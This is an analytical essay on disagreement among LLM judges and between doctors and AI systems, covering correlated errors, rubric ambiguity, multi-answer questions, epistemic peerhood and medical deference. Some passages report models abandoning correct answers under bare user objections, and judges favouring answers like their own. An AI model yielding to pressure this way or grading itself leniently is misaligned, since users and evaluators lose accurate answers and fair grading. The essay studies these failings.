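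Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble each other and deserve high marks. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as right, but only 67% of answers from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

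A judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it will tend to accept a mistake that it would make itself. This can lead it to favour its own answers without anything like loyalty. A reference answer should help, though Verga and colleagues' judges had reference answers and still graded their own answers generously. If a panel's judges all resemble the model they are grading, they may unanimously approve its mistakes.

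Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much judges' errors coincide. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. 100 people had already judged each pair, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for the effective number of sources, the nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed this, and asking the judges to reason in writing first made their errors slightly more alike.

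Other panels have the same problem. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions, and estimates that together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the equivalent for ten judges at about 3.5. If those ten each judge 100 pairs of answers, a statistical test that treats their 1,000 votes as independent will make the result look much more certain than it is.

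Choosing judges from different developers only partly reduces the correlation between them. In Kohli's experiment, the correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same developer and 0.39 for judges from different developers. The difference in *SynthAVE* was larger (0.53 against 0.34). The *SynthAVE* panel was also more accurate than any of its members, while Kohli's panel was about as accurate as its best member on one set of sentences and less accurate than that member on two others.

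Kohli deliberately included many pairs of sentences on which people disagree. At least 80% of the 100 people gave the same answer on only 18% of the pairs, so some of the judges' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on the pairs where people largely agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent judges.

### What a split vote predicts

Although the judges shared many mistakes, their disagreement was still informative. Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and matched the human majority on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the other 681. Sending every split verdict to a person would therefore have caught about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes and missed the 29 that were unanimous. People would also have had to review 430 correct verdicts.

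Panels also tend to disagree where people do. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, used 14 political science studies that sort texts into two categories, such as whether a speech is about taxes. The three researchers each classified 100 texts from every study independently, and had 13 models apply the same written rules. Two models picked at random disagreed roughly 8% of the time on texts where the three people agreed, and about 25% of the time on texts where the people disagreed.

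In Kohli's experiment, the spread of the nine judges' votes matched the spread of the 100 human answers only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.30. A single judge's answers may also indicate uncertainty. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say", and were less certain on questions that divided three human annotators.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that ambiguity in the texts or the rules causes much of the disagreement among both people and models. This is plausible, but people and models could also misread the same text because it is long or sarcastic, even though it has only one correct reading. When judges disagree, a judge may have made a mistake, the rubric (the instructions for grading) may be unclear, or the question may have no single right answer, and each of these calls for a different response.

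### Has a judge made a mistake?

A simple first check is to ask each judge again. If a judge changes its verdict, its vote in the original split was partly chance, and its most common verdict over several runs is a better guide. If every judge is consistent, the split comes from lasting differences between them.

Inconsistent verdicts don't prove that a model judge is at fault. For most of the models Nakamura and colleagues tested, small changes to the prompt altered the verdict more often on texts that people also disagreed about.

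When judges compare two answers, one can also show them the same pair again in the opposite order. The order doesn't affect which answer is better, so a judge that picks whichever answer comes first has contradicted itself. All nine of Kohli's judges leaned towards the first answer, despite an instruction not to. A contradiction on one pair may only mean that the two answers are about equally good, but a judge that contradicts itself on many pairs with a clear winner is unreliable. The program can ignore any vote that changes with the order.

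If these checks remove the split, the program can accept the remaining votes. If they don't, and the question has one right answer, the program should withhold its verdict and pass the case to someone who can find the answer. A judge that often proves wrong should be removed from the panel. Nakamura and colleagues recommend excluding any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its dissent probably reflects poor reading rather than a difficult text.

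### Is the rubric unclear?

Judges can apply different standards to the same answer if the rubric doesn't specify which one to use, just as one diner may calculate a tip before tax and another after. This may explain GPT-4's trouble with the reference answers. The task was to decide whether an answer contained the reference answer, but Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was also drawing on its own knowledge of the subject.

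One can test for this by clarifying the rubric and repeating the grading. Nakamura and colleagues did so for a study that asked whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They added clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three human graders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models' agreement with them reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. This was one study, and its original rules were unusually vague, so clearer rules may help less elsewhere.

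Using fewer categories also raises agreement. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) sorts models' replies to users who disagree with them by whether the model maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned its claim. On replies that two people had classified the same way, the model judge matched them only 45% of the time, but this rose to 85% when the researchers merged the four categories into two. However, the two categories no longer distinguish a model that modified its claim from one that kept it unchanged. Since the two people had agreed on these replies, the rubric can't have been too unclear to apply, so the judge was probably misapplying the finer distinctions.

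If clarification resolves the split, the right response is to rewrite the rubric or the question and grade everything again, including the cases on which the judges agreed. They may have agreed only because they happened to read the vague wording the same way.

### Questions with several right answers

Some disagreements remain however clear the question is. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two medical questions. The question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one right answer, insulin, while the question of which drug is suitable for type 2 diabetes has several. A model that varies its answer to the first question doesn't know the answer, but one that varies its answer to the second may know the subject very well.

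To make this precise, they suppose that each question has a true distribution *p\** over its possible answers, and compare it with the model's distribution *p*. The model's ignorance is the divergence between the two:

divergence = Σ *p\** ln(*p\**/*p*)

If only one answer is right, *p\** is 1 for that answer and the divergence is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives it. If a model's samples are so scattered that no answer has a probability above 0.4, the divergence is at least 0.92 nats, whichever answer is right. This is why disagreement among samples is a good warning on such questions.

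The argument fails when several answers are right. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers when a model is asked for one component of the fire triangle, and Tomov and colleagues estimate their true shares as 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. If a model gives each answer a third of the time, its samples disagree almost as much as possible, yet its divergence from those shares is only 0.004. A model that gives "heat" 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has samples that rarely disagree, but its divergence is about 1.9.

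A better formula for measuring disagreement can't solve this. Any distribution a model produces might match the true one exactly, or the only right answer might be the one to which the model gives the lowest probability. A score calculated from the model's distribution alone is the same in both cases. Adding more models doesn't help either. If three models each put all their probability on a different component, they disagree as much as possible, but their average is almost exactly right.

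Tomov and colleagues tested this with six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how well two measures ranked questions by the models' true divergence, on a scale that works like AUROC.

| Questions | Semantic entropy of one model | Disagreement among three models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, treated as having one right answer | 0.73 to 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| 2,553 questions from a set on ambiguity | 0.57 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.60 |
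| 468 questions from a set with several right answers | 0.52 to 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.51 |

An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), similarly found that uncertainty measures degrade more when a question has several right answers than when its wording is ambiguous.

Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distributions by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each fact. The film *Frozen* has two princesses, for example, and because Elsa gets about twice as many mentions as Anna, her share is 0.67. A model that always answers "Elsa" when asked to name one princess is therefore penalised, even though its answer is always right. The experiment shows that disagreement is a poor guide to whether a model's answers match this distribution, but not that it is equally poor at detecting false answers. Still, a program that abstains whenever samples disagree would give no answer when asked to name a component of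 the fire triangle, though any of the three would be correct.

### Reporting the spread of opinion

Questions of taste and priority come with no list of acceptable answers, so the best test of whether such a question has more than one is whether careful people still differ after reading a clear rubric. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had 21 models and seven people compare pairs of answers, and asked both which answer had more of certain qualities and which was better overall. In one case, all the people agreed about the qualities but split evenly on which answer was better. In another, most people and most models agreed about the qualities but preferred different answers. These raters understood the answers the same way but disagreed about what mattered. Forcing a verdict would hide that disagreement, and changing the rubric to rank the qualities would settle it only by choosing a side.

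When people are divided on a question, the useful result is the share who hold each view, such as "60% preferred the shorter answer". A panel's own votes are a poor estimate of these shares. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of 32 models with the answers of many people on three sets of questions like Kohli's. The models' votes estimated the human shares only about as well as the answers of two to four people picked at random would. Li and colleagues estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would never make the panel worth more than about four people. Asking ten people is therefore a better way to find out how opinion is divided than asking 32 models.

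Nakamura and colleagues show how to reflect the remaining ambiguity in a final figure. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of 100 speeches use emotive language. Eighty are clear, and 30 of those are emotive. The other 20 could reasonably be classified either way, so she can report that the share is between 30% and 50%. In a large collection, she can use disagreement among models to estimate which speeches are ambiguous, and correct the estimate by having people check a random sample. The sample has to include speeches on which the models agreed, since they may all have missed the same second reading.

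## When an AI system counts as a peer

A researcher who asks people to check a model's classifications treats their judgments as the standard. Doctors who use diagnostic software can't always treat their own judgments that way, because some diagnostic software may be about as accurate as they are. If a doctor thinks a scan is normal and the software flags an abnormality, should she respond as she would if an equally good colleague had flagged it?

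### A human tie-breaker

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, propose a "rule of disagreement". A doctor who has made a diagnosis may go ahead if an AI system confirms it. If the system's diagnosis differs, another doctor gives an opinion to break the tie. Their reasons concern responsibility more than accuracy. A colleague whose mistaken second opinion changes the doctor's mind shares the blame for the result, but most people don't want to hold software responsible. The doctor also may not find out why the system reached its conclusion, and then she can't explain to her patient why she followed it.

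Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule makes agreement look safer than it is. A doctor and a system may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, so the doctor needs a reason to treat a match as confirmation. They infer that if disagreement calls for another doctor, agreement does too. The software would then save no time, which they say might be a good reason to reject the rule.

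That inference is too quick. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients, and each is correct for 900 of them. The table compares the results when their errors are independent and when their errors overlap.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| They disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Doctor's mistakes that go to another doctor | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

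In both columns the doctor is wrong in half of the disagreements. When the doctor and the system agree, she is wrong about 1% of the time if their errors are independent and about 6% if they overlap. A hospital with few doctors available for review should therefore send them the disagreements. But reviewing only disagreements could miss half of the doctor's mistakes, and nobody would notice. The hospital could estimate how many it misses by having doctors review a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the system agreed.

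A match is worth even less if the doctor looks at the system's diagnosis before making her own. Kempt and Nagel foresee that she might work backwards to a diagnosis that fits the system's. One of their solutions is software that responds only after she has given her own diagnosis.

### Nudges and compromises

Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, argues that these systems belong in a separate category, "epistemic nudges", and are not superiors, inferiors or peers. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, some experienced clinicians said they consulted AI when they couldn't decide whether a patient had melanoma. Participants disagreed about whether this was like asking a more expert colleague, a peer or a less expert one.

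An AI system that makes a doctor look again can reasonably be called a "nudge", but she also needs to know how much to change her mind if she still disagrees after looking. She should change it much more for a system that is right in nine out of ten disputes than for one that is right in one out of ten. To find out which she has, she must compare the system's reliability with her own, which brings back the question of whether it is a superior, an inferior or a peer.

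In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue that no single rule suits every dispute. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. Dr Parker, who has examined the patient, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

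If Parker simply defers to the system, she ignores what she learned in person, that the patient seems stable and is worried about bleeding. If she overrules it, she may lose useful information it found in data from similar patients. Many guidelines and the European Union's AI Act require that people be able to override such systems, but Pozzi and colleagues complain that these rules don't make clear when to do so. Asking another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might make a third recommendation.

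Pozzi and colleagues suggest looking for the source of the disagreement instead. Parker and the system may have different evidence, weigh the same evidence differently, or prioritize different risks. Parker might prescribe a short course of anticoagulants, which would neither follow the system's recommendation nor dismiss it. This makes sense only if the recommendation gives her reason to think the clot is more dangerous than she had supposed. A treatment isn't good just because it lies between two others, any more than $44 is a good answer to the restaurant bill, and a short course could expose the patient to bleeding and still not protect against the clot.

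They also doubt that the idea of a peer applies easily to AI, because philosophers often define peers by qualities such as intelligence and freedom from bias. This isn't a problem if a peer is anyone or anything as likely as you to be right. But they point out that accuracy is harder to define for treatments than for diagnoses. The system might therefore be Parker's peer in judging whether the patient has a clot, but not in deciding what to do about it.

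### Authority without beliefs

Philosophers similarly disagree about whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, a source that is better placed than you on some subject and to which you may reasonably defer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, contrasts two accounts. The first, which he attributes to Alvin Goldman, requires an authority to have beliefs and be able to give reasons for its judgements. The second, which he attributes to Rico Hauswald, requires only that it be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange prefers the second because some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities. This won't persuade anyone who accepts the first account, since they will say that these systems only appear to be authorities.

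Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, gives two arguments against Hauswald. The first is that if language models are "bullshit machines", producing text without regard for whether it is true, their output deserves no epistemic respect. The second is that they can't be authorities if they can't take responsibility or be held accountable. In the title of his reply, in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, since a clock has no regard for the truth either and we still have good reason to rely on it. Mizrahi's argument about accountability is more persuasive, but it concerns who should answer for a mistake. A doctor can be solely responsible for a diagnosis and still have good reason to change it because of an AI system's output.

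In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison of AI systems with experts against Boisseau's objections. They say the comparison was meant to show only that AI systems can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that they are experts, and they argue that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis, suggests treating AI systems as if they were people giving testimony, without claiming that they have intentions. Philosophers can then reuse what they know about trusting people, but they still have to check in each case that the machine resembles a person in the respects that matter.

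Linda Zagzebski and others hold that a genuine authority's judgement should replace your own reasons. They argue that if the authority is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate. Lange thinks this advice is especially risky with AI. Users may assume that an answer from a system with an impressive record already takes into account everything they know. If the system gives no reasons, users who have given up their own are left with none.

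Lange recommends treating the system's output as one important reason among others. By default you defer, but you hold back if the question is outside the area in which the system has been tested, if there are signs of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if you have evidence that the system probably didn't consider. When none of these applies, you defer completely, which is what Zagzebski would recommend too. So Lange's procedure differs from hers less than his description suggests.

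### Models that have no opinion

In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg objects to treating language models as peers at all. He begins with Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior and common knowledge of each other's credences must agree. If two people with the same prior find that they disagree, each learns that the other has evidence she lacks. Konigsberg argues that language models can't disagree in this sense, for two reasons.

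Konigsberg argues that language models have no beliefs. A model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. If it writes that there is a 70% chance of rain, this may be because those words are a likely continuation of the text, and not because it has a credence of 0.7 in rain. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise denies that language models form beliefs. Konigsberg adds that models have no private evidence. Two copies of one model that receive the same prompt have the same information. Two different models turn prompts into answers differently, but in his view neither has observed anything about the world that the other missed. He calls their differences "pseudo-disagreement" and concludes that they are evidence about the models and not about the world.

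Some researchers have found internal states in language models that correlate with whether a statement is true. Konigsberg replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. Even if he is right that the models have no beliefs, the thermometer is a poor example for him. Its reading gives its own temperature, which is evidence about the room's temperature because the two are usually close.

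The scatter of a thermometer's readings is evidence too. If ten readings taken within a few seconds all lie between 19.9 and 20.1 degrees, random error is small, and you can trust any one of them to about a tenth of a degree unless the thermometer is biased. If they range from 15 to 25, it would be rash to rely on one. Scatter can't reveal a constant error, as when a thermometer always reads three degrees too high or a language model always gives the same wrong date.

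The argument about samples doesn't depend on the model having beliefs either. If a model's sampled answers disagree more often on questions it gets wrong than on questions it gets right, their disagreement is a reason to doubt its most common answer.

In most of the experiments on repeated sampling, disagreement predicted errors better than chance, but there were exceptions, such as Llama 3 8B on graduate-level science questions. Whether disagreement predicts errors therefore needs to be measured for each model and kind of question.

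Konigsberg concedes that wide divergence among models' answers can be a sign that a question is difficult or badly worded, but says this is about how the question relates to the models' training. However, models presumably make more mistakes on questions that are difficult for them, so if divergence is a sign of difficulty, it is also a reason to doubt the answer.

Konigsberg's claim about private evidence is partly right. Two samples from one model have no separate observations to share, but one model's training data might include a letter describing the opening of the Suez Canal that another model's data lacks. Konigsberg would say that this only changes how the model responds to prompts. But reading the letter would also change how a historian responds to questions, and her answer would still carry information from the letter. His warning that agreement among models trained on much the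 same text is weaker evidence than agreement among separate experts is better supported, and studies of the models' shared errors confirm it.

### A record on questions like this one

An AI system can be as likely as you to be right even if it has no beliefs, but you need evidence of this to count it as a peer. The obvious evidence is its record on similar questions. In ethics or philosophy, there may be no agreed answers to check that record against, so it is as hard to tell whether a model is your peer as it is to tell whether a colleague is.

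Even a good record can mislead if it covers too wide a range of cases. Suppose a doctor and a system have each checked the same 1,000 X-rays for fractures, and each was right about 900. They disagreed about 100 and each was right about 50 of those, so they look like peers. But in 60 of the disputes only the system reported a fracture, and it was right 45 times. In the other 40 only the doctor reported one, and she was right 35 times. Whichever reports a fracture is usually right, because in these disputes each overlooks real fractures more often than the other reports false ones. If the doctor treated every dispute as evenly balanced, she would ignore this pattern.

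Developers also replace their models often, and a new version may make different mistakes. A hospital that updates its software has to test it again before relying on the old comparison with its doctors.

### What the system has seen

Two parties can be peers without having the same evidence, but knowing what evidence each has helps explain why they disagree. Parker can tell the system that the patient has bled before and now seems stable. If it then recommends close monitoring, they probably disagreed because they had different evidence. If it still recommends the full dose, it may give the risk of bleeding less weight than she does.

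This test is less reliable with a language model, which may change its recommendation just because Parker emphasised a fact, whether or not it was relevant. She could check by stating an irrelevant fact just as emphatically. Pozzi and colleagues note that the more kinds of evidence a system uses, the harder it is for a doctor to tell which ones affected the result.

Knowing what evidence a model's answer is based on also keeps you from counting the same evidence twice. If you and the model both learned from the same encyclopedia article that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, the model's agreement adds little to your reasons for believing that date.

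### Equally reliable but not independent

Two samples from one model are peers because both come from the same distribution, so they are equally likely to be right. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, each has a 50% chance of being right. But as a second opinion, another sample is much less useful than an independent source that is right just as often.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, of which 80% are easy for it and 20% are misleading. Each answer sampled from it has a 95% chance of being right on an easy question and a 20% chance on a misleading one, so it is right 80% of the time overall. The chance that two samples are both right is 0.8 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.73, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.13. When two samples agree, they are right 0.73/0.86 = 85% of the time. Two independent sources that were each right 80% of the time would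 be right 94% of the time when they agreed.

So a system can be your peer even if it makes the same errors as you, but then its agreement isn't worth much. Medical systems may share doctors' errors because of how developers train them. Pozzi and colleagues report that the philosopher Thomas Grote and the data scientist Philipp Berens consider it reasonable for a doctor to defer to an algorithm that has probably learned from the opinions of several expert clinicians. Such training may make the algorithm accurate, but if most experts overlook some early sign of skin cancer, the algorithm will probably learn to overlook it too.

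Pozzi and colleagues also suggest that a doctor and a system that track different indicators are independent sources. Tracking different indicators should reduce the overlap in their errors, but it doesn't guarantee independence. For example, a doctor who examines the patient and a system that analyses the scan may both miss the same rare disease.

### One draw or a settled answer

A friend who works out the restaurant bill usually gives you one considered answer, but a language model's answer can vary each time it is asked. If you calculate $43 and the model gives $43 in seven samples out of ten, you have a three in ten chance of getting a different answer when you ask only once. You may then think that a peer disagrees with you, even though the model's usual answer is the same as yours.

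She can avoid this by sampling the model several times and comparing her answer with its most common one. She should also reword the question because, as Konigsberg points out, a model may give contradictory answers to the same question in different words. If its answer changes with the wording, it has no settled answer for her to agree or disagree with.

A single sample from a model is still evidence. If single samples are right 90% of the time on similar questions, this one deserves as much weight as any other source with that accuracy. But the accuracy must have been measured using the same procedure that produced the answer. A company that reports its model's accuracy from a vote among 64 samples hasn't shown that one sample is equally reliable.

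### Giving way to reasons or to pressure

Peers can improve their answers by discussing them if they change their minds more readily when they are wrong than when they are right. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports how 14 language models responded when a simulated user challenged their answers to 210 questions on subjects such as health, law and history. After each answer, the user raised objections from a set of templates, which ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false" and did not depend on whether the answer was right.

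The models kept their original claim in 65% of 32,340 replies. They modified it in 18%, abandoned it without a substitute in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. An apology was a poor sign that a model had changed its answer. A third of the replies contained one, and 59% of those kept the original claim.

On factual questions, about 96% of the first answers were right, so almost every objection to them was mistaken. But persistence alone doesn't make a model a good peer, since a model that never gave way would also keep its wrong answers. Yielding to a bare denial can be reasonable, because a well-informed user's claim that an answer is false is some evidence against it, just as the friend's "$45" is evidence against $43 before he explains his arithmetic. A better test would compare how often models abandon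 right and wrong answers, both after a bare denial and after a good argument.

An earlier experiment by Philippe Laban and colleagues comes closer to this. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after a simple "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. In the newer study, the main model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was also one of the 14 models assessed, though a second judge found much the same overall pattern. The researchers collected only one reply to each objection, so they couldn't measure how a model would respond in a longer argument.

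When a user keeps objecting until a model agrees with her, its agreement is more like a student repeating what the teacher says than a second opinion. To find out whether the model supports her view, she can ask the question in a new conversation without revealing what she thinks.

An AI system's first answer can be evidence even if the system doesn't respond to reasons, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence even though arguments can't change it. Responsiveness to reasons matters when the user wants to treat the system's answer after a discussion as better than its first answer.

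### When the system is the better judge

A system that is right more often than you are isn't your peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require you to treat it as one. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, a doctor 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If both answers are equally likely beforehand and the two disagree, the odds in favour of the system's answer are (0.95/0.05)/(0.8/0.2) = 19/4, a probability of about 83%. The doctor should usually adopt the system's diagnosis, but with less confidence than the 95% she would have if she ignored her own opinion, so it may be worth ordering another test.

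The tie-breaking rule can fail here. Suppose a second doctor, also right 80% of the time, agrees with the first. If all three make independent errors, the odds still favour the system by 19/(4 × 4), or about 1.2 to 1, which gives it a 54% chance of being right. That chance is higher if the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes. A hospital that let the second doctor decide would therefore get more of these cases wrong than right.

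A doctor's opinion can still outweigh a better system's if she is unusually sure. Suppose her confidence is well calibrated, and for this patient it is 98%. Her odds of being right are 49 to 1 and the system's are 19 to 1, so when they disagree, her answer has about a 72% chance of being right. If she deferred to the system, she would choose the less likely diagnosis. This counts against Zagzebski's claim that mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate, though it does make you less accurate if you give that opinion too much weight.

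Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people in an online fact-checking experiment moved too little towards AI predictions, and that overconfidence in their own information was an important cause. Most of the radiologists in the earlier experiment would have been more accurate if they had copied the system. Lange is right that a perfect reasoner would weigh the system's output with her other evidence, but a less careful person might do better to defer. A hospital can find out which of its doctors should defer by recording how often each is right when they overrule the system.

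Deferring also has drawbacks. In the fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when the AI prediction was confident. If a doctor stops examining scans closely whenever the system seems sure, her agreement with it provides no extra check. Lange worries that experts who always defer will eventually lose the skill they need to notice when a system is wrong. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors diagnose some patients before they see the system's answer. This would also keep the hospital's comparison of the doctors with the system up to date.

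Greater accuracy doesn't settle every practical question either. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, which discusses English law, argues that a system's statistical superiority can't by itself give doctors a duty to adopt it. A system that estimates risks better than Parker does may also be no better at deciding which risks to take. Suppose it correctly estimates that the patient has a 4% chance of serious harm from the clot without treatment and a 3% chance of a serious bleed with it. A patient who has bled badly before may still prefer to go without the drugs, and it would be odd for Parker to call that a mistake.
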